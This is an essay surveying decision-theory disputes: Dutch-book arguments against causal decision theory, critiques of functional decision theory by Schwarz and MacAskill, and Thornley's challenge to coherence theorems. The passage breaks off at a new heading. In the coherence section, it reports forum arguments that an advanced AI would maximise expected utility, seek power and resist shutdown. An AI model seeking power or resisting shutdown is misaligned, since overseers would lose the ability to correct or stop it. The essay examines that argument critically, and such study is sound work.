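Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, discusses a problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention as closely related to their own. Solomon shows that CDT recommends the risky option in that problem only if the agent is risk-neutral. A causal theorist can therefore either accept risk aversion and choose the safe option, or hold that risk aversion is irrational and reject the intuition that the safe option is better. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that their buyer is risk-neutral. To use the first defence against them,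 a causal theorist would have to explain why a rational buyer should be so cautious with a single dollar.

Others have asked whether a sure loss counts against CDT in particular. Conitzer himself had published a Dutch book against EDT in 2015, in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. It uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake someone once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and erase her memory in between. Another version replaces the memory loss with two people who share a bank account, though Conitzer is less sure that a joint loss shows either of them to be irrational. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) uses the Sleeping Beauty problem against CDT. "Thirders" say that on waking the sleeper should give heads a probability of one third, and "halfers" say one half. Christopher Hitchcock had constructed a Dutch book against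 CDT halfers in 2004, so people who follow CDT can be made to lose money whichever answer they accept.

Rothfus (2024), in *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice*, argues that on the assumptions that make CDT and EDT inconsistent over time, every theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates has a similar problem. If so, the loss of $0.20 is weaker evidence against CDT than it first appears. This doesn't affect the argument from the original offer, because that offer involves only one decision.

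Academic papers have also reached conclusions similar to Demski's own. Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues without a betting argument that an agent's beliefs about what would happen if it took an action collapse into its evidential probabilities, once we account for how it would update on learning that it had taken that action. Fusco starts from assumptions that both classical causal theorists and their critics accept. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, develops the tickle defence. He argues that an EDT agent that examines its own beliefs and desires carefully enough will stop seeing its act as evidence about the prediction and choose as CDT does. Demski likewise thought that EDT agents take both boxes more readily than people suppose.

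### The two versions compared

| | *Dutch-Booking CDT* | Demski's revised post | Oesterheld and Conitzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | CDT in Death in Damascus, and perhaps elsewhere | Any theory whose causal and evidential expectations differ for an act the agent might do | CDT as usually stated, for a predictable buyer |
| Loss | 0.5 | d, which shrinks with the probability of the act | $0.25 on average, or $0.20 for certain |
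| Main gap found | Adding a bet can change the act | Nobody has specified a suitable source of uncertainty about the act | A buyer whose randomising goes unpunished can escape |
| Literature cited | None | Mostly forum posts | About forty works |

Demski wanted an argument that would constrain every possible account of logical counterfactuals, and his revised argument does so if it works. Oesterheld and Conitzer made a much narrower claim and established it more firmly. Their central step adds three probabilities and assumes only that the buyer has some beliefs about the boxes and maximises expected value. One reader of the announcement searched the paper for a hidden contradiction, raised several objections, and withdrew the main ones after Oesterheld answered them.

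Demski's wording caused more trouble. He defined "CDT" broadly enough to include TDT, then wrote that CDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which TDT does not do. A reader asked which he meant, and Demski admitted the slip. Another reader found a leftover drafting note, marked "XXX", about inserting a passage on free will, and Demski fixed it. Small errors remain in both final versions. In one sentence of the revised post, the agent sells the bet for b instead of d. In the journal version, the seller thinks "Eeny, meeny, miny, moe" when it should be the buyer.

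The journal article makes many more connections to earlier work than Demski's forum post does. Arif Ahmed had published a two-stage Dutch book against CDT in 2014. As Schwarz describes it in *A dutch book against CDT?*, an agent may press a button, which costs $1 if a predictor foresaw it and pays $1 if she didn't. The agent can then bet that her prediction was right, winning $0.50 or losing $1.50. An agent that presses and bets loses $0.50 either way, and on Ahmed's reading CDT can lead it to do both. (Schwarz replies that a CDT agent that picks the best of its stable choices won't press.) Demski didn't mention this work. A commenter under his revised post pointed him to a later, unpublished paper of Ahmed's, which Oesterheld and Conitzer cite along with the 2014 book. When Oesterheld announced the article on the forum, he acknowledged Demski's post and an almost identical scenario that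 Stuart Armstrong had posted in January 2020. The article's bibliography lists neither, although it does cite Yudkowsky's TDT report.

Posting on the forum saved less time than one might expect. Demski mentioned in his first note that Oesterheld was working on similar ideas, and the journal published the article online two years later, on 23 January 2021. Demski's revised argument reflects what he thought in November or early December 2019, and he warned readers that he had made further progress since. He posted it on 11 June 2020, but a software fault involving GreaterWrong kept it off LessWrong's front page, though some people found it through direct links. Someone at the site noticed the problem and reposted it on 27 October, more than four months after Demski first posted it and less than three months before the journal article appeared.

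Demski's first note now has a notice at the top that a much better version has superseded it, and a similar notice under his question links to the same version. Diffractor's objection is still there, so readers can see why the first version needed replacing. The revised post has no such notice about Mennen's objection, so readers have to go to the comments to learn that its main assumption is disputed. The journal article has no comments, and Schwarz's reply is on his own blog, where nobody has responded to it.

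## Functional decision theory before a referee and before a forum

Oesterheld and Conitzer published their argument against causal decision theory (CDT) in a journal. Yudkowsky and Soares also submitted their paper on functional decision theory (FDT) to a philosophy journal, which rejected it. One of the referees, Wolfgang Schwarz, then published his report on his blog. The following year another philosopher, William MacAskill, posted a critique of the paper on LessWrong, where supporters of the theory could answer him.

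### The claims in the paper

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, FDT agents gain more utility than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem and more than agents using evidential decision theory (EDT) in the smoking problem. They also do better than both kinds of agent when a driver decides whether to rescue a stranded traveller.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two other arguments for the theory but say that both get their force from this one. The first is that CDT and EDT agents would gladly bind themselves in advance to take only one of two transparent boxes, and it should be rational to do what they would have bound themselves to do. The second is that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what the boxes contain, whereas an FDT agent never expects information to make it worse off. They add that anyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be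 strange if the correct theory left her with less.

They claim only that FDT agents do best in "fair" problems, a class they admit they can't yet define. They also say that FDT satisfies a representation theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules must choose as if maximising expected utility, so it would give FDT the same formal foundation as CDT.

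In one of their examples, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the agent pays her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. When the threat arrives, CDT and EDT agents pay, because they would otherwise lose a million. An FDT agent considers how often it would receive such threats if it refused to pay. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay with probability p, refusing costs p × $1,000,000 on average, and paying costs $1,000. The FDT agent therefore refuses whenever p is below 0.1%, and they accept this conclusion even though the threat has already arrived.

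Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the agent should still refuse with the letter in its hand, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusal will cost the full million. (They write that it would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%.)

### Schwarz's disagreement with the theory

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) says he advised the editors to ask for major revisions to the paper he refereed. They rejected it because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems. He thinks it could have been published after a few more rounds, and notes that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

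He also thinks the theory is wrong, but he didn't hold that against the paper, since the arguments in published papers rarely convince him either. He judged the paper by whether it made a significant point, explained that point clearly, placed it correctly in the literature and supported it with coherent arguments. He thought the paper met only the first of these standards.

Schwarz's disagreement with functional decision theory starts with blackmail. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and is certain never to face a similar choice again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to follow the theory and refuse, because the victim can no longer avoid being threatened. He concedes that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

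Schwarz then questions whether FDT agents do better. Among people who have already received the threat, CDT agents do far better, because they lose $1 while FDT agents are ruined. Over a lifetime, FDT agents may do better, because fewer people will threaten them. An engineer building an agent would care about lifetime results, but Schwarz points out that giving a CDT agent different values could achieve much the same results. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay, so blackmailers will leave it alone.

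Schwarz's own counterexample is called Procreation. Someone is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values even a miserable existence. So FDT recommends that he have children.

Suppose a miserable life is worth 40, a good life 100 and not existing 0. If r is the probability that the father's choice would have matched, not having children is worth 100 × (1 − r) under FDT. An FDT agent therefore has children if r is above 60%, and gets a life worth 40. A CDT agent with the same father treats its existence as settled, so it has no children and gets a life worth 100.

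Procreation has the same structure as the first problem that drnickbone posted against timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2012. In both, someone else has already followed the theory and everyone benefits from the result, but only the theory's own followers must treat that result as depending on their choice. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that such a problem is unfair to FDT, but they would first need the missing definition of fairness.

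A reader of Schwarz's blog argued that the story is contradictory, because the line could never have begun if every ancestor followed FDT and had a father in the same position. Schwarz replied that he had supposed only that the father probably followed FDT. This reply succeeds because the contradiction requires certainty at every generation. He also said he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better than CDT agents in this case.

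### Schwarz's reasons against publication

Schwarz's first complaint was that the paper confuses what would happen if an agent took one box with what would be the case if FDT recommended taking one box. Suppose the agent can see that the large transparent box is empty. If it took only that box, it would get an empty box, as any English speaker would agree. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write as if it would get a million, but their theory concerns the second question. Schwarz advised them to keep to that question and drop their claims about the first.

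But for any act that FDT doesn't in fact recommend, this supposition is mathematically false. Schwarz saw three difficulties:

- When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking two boxes, the second box would be empty, but it would also contain a million and a round square.
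- Someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic should, by the usual rules of probability, be certain of whatever follows from them. An agent that keeps the axioms while supposing that FDT has a different output breaks this rule, so its revised beliefs are no longer proper probabilities.
- If FDT had a different output for one problem, it is unclear whether its outputs for other problems would stay the same. If they changed too, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other problem.

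Joyce's theorem assumes that an agent's beliefs remain coherent when it supposes an act, and that the act takes place under that supposition. The second difficulty casts doubt on the first assumption, and blackmail seems to violate the other. If FDT recommended refusing, the blackmailer would probably have left the agent alone, and there would have been nothing to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on Joyce's remark that theories can differ in how they evaluate hypothetical acts, but the theorem limits those differences. Unless Yudkowsky and Soares can show that FDT stays within these limits, they need their own theorem.

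Schwarz also complained that the paper ignored two similar proposals, Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and the one in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. (The public version of May 2018 cites a later article by Gauthier but nothing by Fisher.) He thought the paper's criticism of rival theories was mostly unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote as if everyone agreed that CDT and EDT give wrong answers in the well-known cases. Schwarz knew of no case where he thought CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong, and he suspected that Arif Ahmed would say the same for EDT.

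### MacAskill's bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) addresses the people Schwarz was writing about. Carl Shulman had suggested that MacAskill make a quick, informal attempt to understand why LessWrong's contributors took FDT seriously when academic decision theorists didn't. MacAskill warned that the note was sloppier than a philosophy paper and that he probably wouldn't have time to answer comments.

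His main example is called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that it would take Right. She was wrong once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict its behaviour again.

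CDT and EDT agents take Right. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left, because if its algorithm output "Left", the simulation would have output "Left" too and there would be no bomb. This breaks a rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act will bring should choose the act with the most utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this rule.

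Both answers come from simple calculations. Let C be the amount, in dollars, that the agent would pay to avoid burning to death. Once the agent has seen the bomb, Left costs C and Right costs $100, so Right is better. Before the prediction, an agent that will take Left even if it sees a bomb has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of finding one, so its average cost is C ÷ 10²⁴. An agent that will take Right always pays $100. Left is therefore the cheaper policy unless C is more than $10²⁶. If C were $10 million, a policy of taking Left would cost $10⁻¹⁷ on average.

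One commenter noticed that this calculation depends on something MacAskill hadn't specified, namely whether the simulated agent sees a bomb. The average costs of the three obvious policies are:

| Policy | Simulated agent sees a bomb | Simulated agent sees no bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | C ÷ 10²⁴ | C ÷ 10²⁴ |
| Always take Right | $100 | $100 |
| Take Right only if there is a bomb | Just under $100 | $100 ÷ 10²⁴ |

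If the simulated agent sees no bomb, the third policy is best: take Left on seeing no bomb and Right on seeing one. The simulated agent then chooses Left, and the real agent survives even if the predictor makes a mistake. FDT would therefore recommend Right to an agent who sees a bomb, as MacAskill thinks it should. His objection applies only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too.

The same commenter thought this version does pose a problem, at least for people. An agent that sees a bomb can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it cares only about itself, it can reason that it should take Right, because taking Left would burn it if it is real, and its choice makes no difference to it if it is the simulation. Updateless decision theory (UDT) can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person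 in them is "me". The commenter didn't think this mattered for AI, since nobody needs to build an AI with such values. Another participant objected that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before looking, but then agreed that someone who hadn't committed would be rational to take Right.

### Judging the act or the policy

Demski had commented on MacAskill's draft, and he posted his comments under the finished version. He compared the agent in Bomb to a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses, and then complains that the bet looks foolish in hindsight. The odds were a trillion trillion to one that an agent disposed to take Left would do better than one disposed to take Right. He thought a theory should choose the policy with the highest expected value under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent learns the outcome.

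MacAskill had already replied to this in his note. Suppose someone thought they preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found they prefer hummus. By their earlier beliefs, avocado is the better choice, but they should obviously have the hummus. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what the agent learns. Even by the earlier beliefs, "eat whichever I turn out to like" is better than "eat avocado whatever happens". This answer works because nobody predicts which sandwich the person will choose. The two ways of judging give different answers only if what an agent would do after an observation affects how likely it is to make that observation.

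An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a less alarming example. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. The agent owes $1 if it loses. If it wins, she pays it $2, but only if she predicted that it would pay after losing. An agent that pays when it loses gains an average of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that has just lost should keep its dollar, so an agent that follows the principle never collects anything. The principle also implies that the rescued traveller shouldn't pay the driver. Several commenters thought this discredited it. It does show that nobody can accept Guaranteed Payoffs and still think the traveller should pay, but a committed causal theorist will say that the traveller shouldn't.

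Commenters answered both critics by citing Soares's more ambitious reply to this kind of objection. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), he argues that an agent chooses well by making bad outcomes contradictory. A program that examines its options and returns the best one is useful because returning a worse one would be a contradiction. Similarly, if the predictor in Bomb were perfect, an agent that would take Left could never find a bomb there. Asking what it should do if it found one assumes an impossible situation.

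That is a good answer for perfect predictors, but the predictors in Bomb and in all of Schwarz's cases can make mistakes. The agent's disposition then makes the bad outcome very unlikely but not impossible, as one commenter acknowledged in adapting Soares's slogan. MacAskill can still ask what the agent should do in the one case in 10²⁴ when the predictor errs.

Demski therefore proposed that anyone who states a decision problem should also explain how agents come to face it, and that agents should be judged by how well they do across that whole process. By this standard, Bomb counts in favour of FDT. Demski recognised that MacAskill had described the problem from the point of view of someone who already knows about the bomb, and that UDT in effect "changes the problem". But MacAskill considers it essential that the agent is in that position now.

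Nobody in this exchange disputed the arithmetic. MacAskill judged an act by what it will bring about from the moment of choice, while Demski judged a policy by its average results from the start. MacAskill thought Yudkowsky and Soares had confused the two. He collected many of their claims about utility and found that some concern the results of FDT agents, others an average over repeated trials, and others what an agent would receive in possible worlds other than its own. He concluded that most of these claims are about which procedure an agent should run, whereas CDT and EDT are meant to define which acts are right.

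He suggested using CDT to decide both which act is right and what sort of person to be. In a prisoner's dilemma, he argued, the right act is to defect, but it may be better to be someone who cooperates if others can tell what sort of person one is. Demski replied that the two answers ought to agree, and that it counts against a theory if its followers would, by its own standards, be better replaced by followers of another. CDT and EDT agents choosing a theory for future problems would often choose FDT, while an FDT agent would choose FDT again.

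Demski's reply is strong for a designer, who chooses a program before anyone has predicted what it will do. It is weaker for an agent already standing in front of the bomb, because it assumes that good advice for a designer is also good advice for the agent. One commenter suspected that the horror of the example was distorting people's judgement, because most people would refuse $100 to press a button that had a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death. The commenter proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Taking Left then seems less mad, but the disagreement remains, because the agent still knowingly pays $1,000 when it could have paid $100.

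### When two things run the same algorithm

MacAskill's other objections concern what counts as a prediction of the agent's own algorithm. He imagined two calculators, one of them foreign, that are identical except that the foreign one displays a minus sign exactly when the other doesn't. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each answer and then negates it. If the sign has the opposite meaning abroad, the two calculators run the same algorithm and write the results differently. MacAskill thought that nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is correct. If he is right, there is no fact about whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm, and FDT gives no definite advice even in Newcomb's problem.

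One commenter replied that the calculators are obviously equivalent, because a simple translation turns either set of outputs into the other. A simulation that answers "une boîte" matches an agent that answers "one box". This reply doesn't address MacAskill's further point that there may be far too many translations. If some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under a strange enough translation, the agent would have to suppose that the economy would change with its choice. Demski agreed that a successful account of when two systems run the same algorithm must exclude such matches, and that nobody had one. He thought people needed one anyway, for instance to tell whether a physical system is suffering, if suffering depends on what the system computes.

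Another objection was that FDT agents would take two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor doesn't have to simulate the agent, and might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. An English agent's choice has no effect on its nationality, so FDT tells it to take both boxes. MacAskill thought this removed much of the reason for wanting the theory. Several commenters thought FDT was right here, because an English agent will find the opaque box empty whatever it does. Demski was more sympathetic to the objection. He suggested that an agent's choice might be weakly connected with the choices of people like it, and thought a theory of logical counterfactuals would also need to handle such cases.

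MacAskill also objected that FDT's advice changes abruptly at arbitrary points. Suppose a physical condition makes people likely to take one box and independently causes that box to contain money. Under FDT, this is mere correlation, so the agent should take both boxes. Now suppose someone examines the agent for the same condition and fills the box accordingly. A supporter of FDT would presumably want the agent to take one box. But a long series of cases could connect these two, with examiners who understand less and less of what they are doing, and somewhere in that series a tiny change must reverse FDT's advice.

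Commenters answered that every theory has such reversals. If the price of one hotel rises a penny at a time, at some point a traveller will switch to another. That is true, but the two hotels are equally good value at that point, whereas MacAskill worries that the value of taking one box would itself jump. FDT avoids this only if dependence comes in degrees. Let d be the amount by which the probability of a full box would rise if the agent's function returned "one box" instead of "two boxes". The advantage of taking one box is then d × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which passes smoothly through zero at d = 0.1%. So FDT need not be discontinuous, but its supporters would have to explain how to measure d. Drescher had asked Yudkowsky for much the same thing almost ten years earlier.

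Demski thought CDT faced this difficulty too. He argued that because physics is mathematics, asking what would happen if an agent moved differently also means supposing a mathematical falsehood. A commenter replied that physicists can describe a system with equations and still work out what would follow if something suddenly changed its state. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. He responded to Schwarz's worry about incoherent probabilities by pointing to logical inductors, which don't have to be certain of everything that follows from their beliefs. He admitted that they hadn't yet provided the counterfactuals FDT needs.

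### A version in a philosophy journal

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), a different paper on FDT, did pass peer review and appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals. Benjamin Levinstein is an academic philosopher, and he and Soares chose what to argue more carefully than Yudkowsky and Soares had.

The anonymised manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* leaves out the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem and makes no claim about Joyce's theorem. Levinstein and Soares treat Newcomb's problem as inconclusive because intuitions about it are so divided. They rely instead on cases where they expect most readers to agree, such as Death on Olympus. In this case, Death has accurately predicted where the agent will be, and the agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo or climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. The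 climb costs $1,001, but someone who dies on Olympus gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Both cities are better than Olympus wherever Death is. A CDT agent therefore picks a city, where Death finds it, and gets nothing. An FDT agent assumes that Death will be wherever it goes, so it climbs Olympus and gets 500. An EDT agent also climbs. Levinstein and Soares use XOR blackmail to distinguish FDT from EDT, since only the EDT agent pays in that case.

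They also state the theory's limits more openly. They base the theory on suppositions about what the agent's algorithm would output, as Schwarz had recommended, though nothing suggests he was the reason. They acknowledge that FDT needs an account of logically impossible suppositions and of similarity between algorithms, and that without one it will "remain underspecified in important respects". They accept that an FDT agent should take both boxes if the predictor goes only by eye colour, so they had already conceded the point behind MacAskill's example of the Scots and the English.

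In one of Levinstein and Soares's cases, FDT agents may end up worse off than others. A brain lesion, which 20% of people have, makes its carriers more willing to shoot a tyrant but also makes them miss. A hit is worth 10 and a miss −30. Levinstein and Soares assume that the lesion sometimes overrides the agent's reasoning, and that FDT agents should consider only the cases where it doesn't. In those cases, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 on average, so FDT recommends it. People who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, because so many shooters have the lesion. Levinstein and Soares reasonably reply that this is due to factors outside FDT's control, but causal theorists say the same about Newcomb's problem.

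### The argument in 2026

On 29 June 2026, a critic with philosophical training posted *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* on LessWrong and the related Effective Altruism Forum. The critic recommended Schwarz and MacAskill to readers and repeated many of their points, including Bomb and the calculators. The post originally said that one academic decision theorist accepted FDT, meaning Levinstein, the academic co-author of the version in the *Journal of Philosophy*. The critic then learned that he doesn't accept it and corrected the number to zero. One commenter objected that the count left out philosophers at AI companies and other organisations outside universities, some of whom accept a form of FDT.

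*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* adds a principle called "equivalent predictions", which holds that if two ways of predicting an agent always give the same result, it shouldn't matter which one the predictor used. In one example, a gene matches people's choices in Newcomb's problem 99.9% of the time. One predictor looks for the gene. Another simulates the agent and makes errors in exactly the same cases as the first. The critic argued that FDT recommends taking two boxes against the first predictor and one against the second, although their predictions never differ.

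A commenter replied that FDT recommends taking two boxes against both predictors. If the simulation always agrees with the gene, and the agent's decision can't change the gene, the decision can't change the simulation's result either. This argument is convincing if the two predictors would agree whatever the agent decided. If they agree only in the cases that actually occur, a supporter of FDT can reject the principle, because the predictions would have differed if the agent's function had returned something else. The critic would then say that this last claim has no clear meaning, which is Schwarz's objection again.

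Someone else suggested testing whether two calculators run the same algorithm by asking whether knowing the output of one helps to work out the output of the other. On this test, an agent facing a predictor should suppose that its own code returns "one box" and see what it can infer about the prediction. This is very close to the definition that Yudkowsky had emailed to Drescher, and Drescher's digit of pi is a counterexample to it. Another commenter gave a more careful answer for simple cases. If one agent's program is a translation of the other's into a language that differs only in its use of capital letters, one can prove that translating never changes what a program does, and so that the two agents will choose alike. This covers exact translations, but not a predictor that uses a rough model of the agent.

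The critic also insisted that decision theories are about which decisions are rational, not about what dispositions to have or how to program an AI. Some supporters would accept that division. A commenter under MacAskill's post had already explained FDT in purely causal terms. On this account, CDT would advise someone to build a certain kind of agent, and the right act is whatever that agent would do. On 8 July 2026, a LessWrong post proposed in its title to reframe the forum's decision theories as "commitment theory". GreaterWrong lists that post at 61 points and the critic's at −13.

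Reading FDT as a theory of commitments resolves much of the dispute. Before the prediction in Bomb, a causal theorist would also commit to Left, since the commitment would save $100 at almost no risk. But this reading has to specify when the agent commits, because a causal theorist who commits after the prediction will commit to Right. FDT also requires an agent to act on a commitment it never made. The theory's supporters and critics still disagree about this requirement, and calling FDT a theory of commitments doesn't justify it.

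### What the referee and the forum each found

Schwarz checked the paper against the literature and the theorems it relied on. He found a doubtful claim about Joyce's theorem and some missing references, neither of which MacAskill mentions. Schwarz's blackmail case raises the same issue as Bomb, but it attracted less discussion on the forums. He didn't ask how to tell whether two things run the same algorithm, and he seems not to have known that forum users had published a problem very similar to Procreation six years earlier.

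MacAskill asked about algorithms at length, and the commenters found the ambiguity in Bomb that he had missed. They also gave a better explanation than the paper of what "more utility" might mean. Demski thought Yudkowsky and Soares had "dropped the ball" by not defining it. He proposed limiting the claim to problems that one can draw as a tree of chance events and one agent's choices, where the best policy is well defined and no problem can be unfair in the paper's sense. But commenters had trouble keeping track of what the forum had already learned. In 2026 one asked why an FDT agent shouldn't take Left unless it saw a bomb, a question someone had already worked out in 2019.

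People on both sides corrected themselves. MacAskill added Demski's points to his note before posting it, Demski withdrew his argument about physics, and the 2026 critic revised the stated number of academic supporters. None of these corrections led to a revised theory. Demski described FDT as a deliberately vague umbrella term and directed readers to UDT for the details, so an objection to one formulation need not count against the others. The public version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper still contains the claim that Joyce's theorem applies to FDT.

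## Whether an agent that cannot be exploited must maximise expected utility

Under all the theories in the earlier cases, an agent should maximise expected utility. People on the forums also argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would do so, whatever its designers intended. They reasoned that if an agent's choices don't fit a utility function, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with less of what it wants. A capable AI would avoid such losses, so it would behave as an expected-utility maximiser. Many contributors inferred that it would also seek power and resist shutdown, because an agent can usually achieve more of its goals while it is running.

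In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley traced the claim that agents that can't be exploited must maximise expected utility to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, and quoted more than a dozen papers and posts that made it. Thornley thought the claim was wrong about agents that can't rank all their options, and that the error had gone uncorrected for over a decade.

### Options an agent cannot rank

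The best-known theorem on expected utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that give each outcome a certain probability. A utility function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent likes the first at least as much as the second, or the second at least as much as the first.
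- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is unchanged.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and Y to some other mixture of them.

Completeness rules out what Thornley calls a "preferential gap", a lack of preference between two options that can persist when one is slightly improved. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. In contrast, an agent that is indifferent between two pots that each hold $10 will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Completeness can seem trivially true because an agent that faces two options has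 to do something, but an agent may choose arbitrarily because of either indifference or a preferential gap.

Such a gap seems to expose the agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A⁻ the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but can't rank either against B. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a scheme like this in 1997:

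1. The agent holds A, and a trader offers B for it. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers A⁻ for B. The agent doesn't prefer B to A⁻, so it may accept again.

The agent has now lost a dollar, even if it knew from the start what the trader would offer, but its preferences never required it to accept. An agent with circular preferences is in a worse position. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little for each swap and keep trading indefinitely.

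### A committee whose members can veto

John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, described a system with incomplete preferences that no trader can pump. A committee chooses a pizza, and every member must approve any change. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. If each topping is worth 1 to the member who likes it, the utilities are:

| Pizza | First member | Second member |
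|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

If the committee has plain cheese, it will accept pepperoni, which raises the first member's utility from 0 to 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. It will then refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom, because the first member's utility would drop back to 0. If it had started with mushroom, the second member would have blocked a swap to pepperoni. The committee will trade either pizza for one with both toppings.

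If the committee trades only when one member gains and neither loses, every trade raises the sum of the two members' utilities, so no series of trades can bring the committee back to a pizza it has given up. Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options, although it may need more than two members.

He had become interested in the question because of financial markets, which are very hard to exploit but generally don't have a single utility function. The trades a market will accept depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, and therefore on its history. He suggested that a committee might also be a better model of a human mind than a single maximiser. He left open how to extend the result to uncertain outcomes.

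### What the cited theorems prove

Thornley looked up the theorems people had cited for the claim. None of them connects expected utility with avoiding losses in the way the claim requires.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | It doesn't mention losses |
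| Dutch book arguments for probability | Beliefs that break the rules of probability allow a sure loss | It concerns beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | It concerns beliefs and doesn't mention losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

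A policy is dominated if another available policy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Omohundro had tried to show that an agent that avoids dominated policies must maximise expected utility, but according to Thornley he overlooked completeness. He assumed that preferences without cycles put all the options in a single order, but Wentworth's committee is a counterexample. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness.

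Thornley also described a policy that protects an agent from money pumps for completeness. The agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down, so after swapping A for B, it refuses A⁻. Keeping B doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A⁻ to B.

He argued that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, where B is worse than A. Under the policy, it must take C, which would be a problem only if it preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw being left with only worse options would have kept A.

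Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, while the claim about AI is a prediction. A philosopher could object that Thornley's policy is irrational because it lets options no longer on offer affect a choice. But if a capable agent might follow the policy anyway, the money pump gives little reason to expect its preferences to be complete.

Some readers objected to the title of *There are no coherence theorems*. One commenter called it "just straightforwardly wrong" and wanted a stronger case against completeness. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, offered a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on every move from one possible world to another and never pays on balance for a round trip. If such an agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to go back from world 3 to world 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but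 replied that it rules out circular preferences, not every departure from expected utility. Shah acknowledged that the theorem assumed completeness by giving every move a price. They agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier authors had made a serious mistake or had just left some assumptions unstated.

### A contract that completes the committee's preferences

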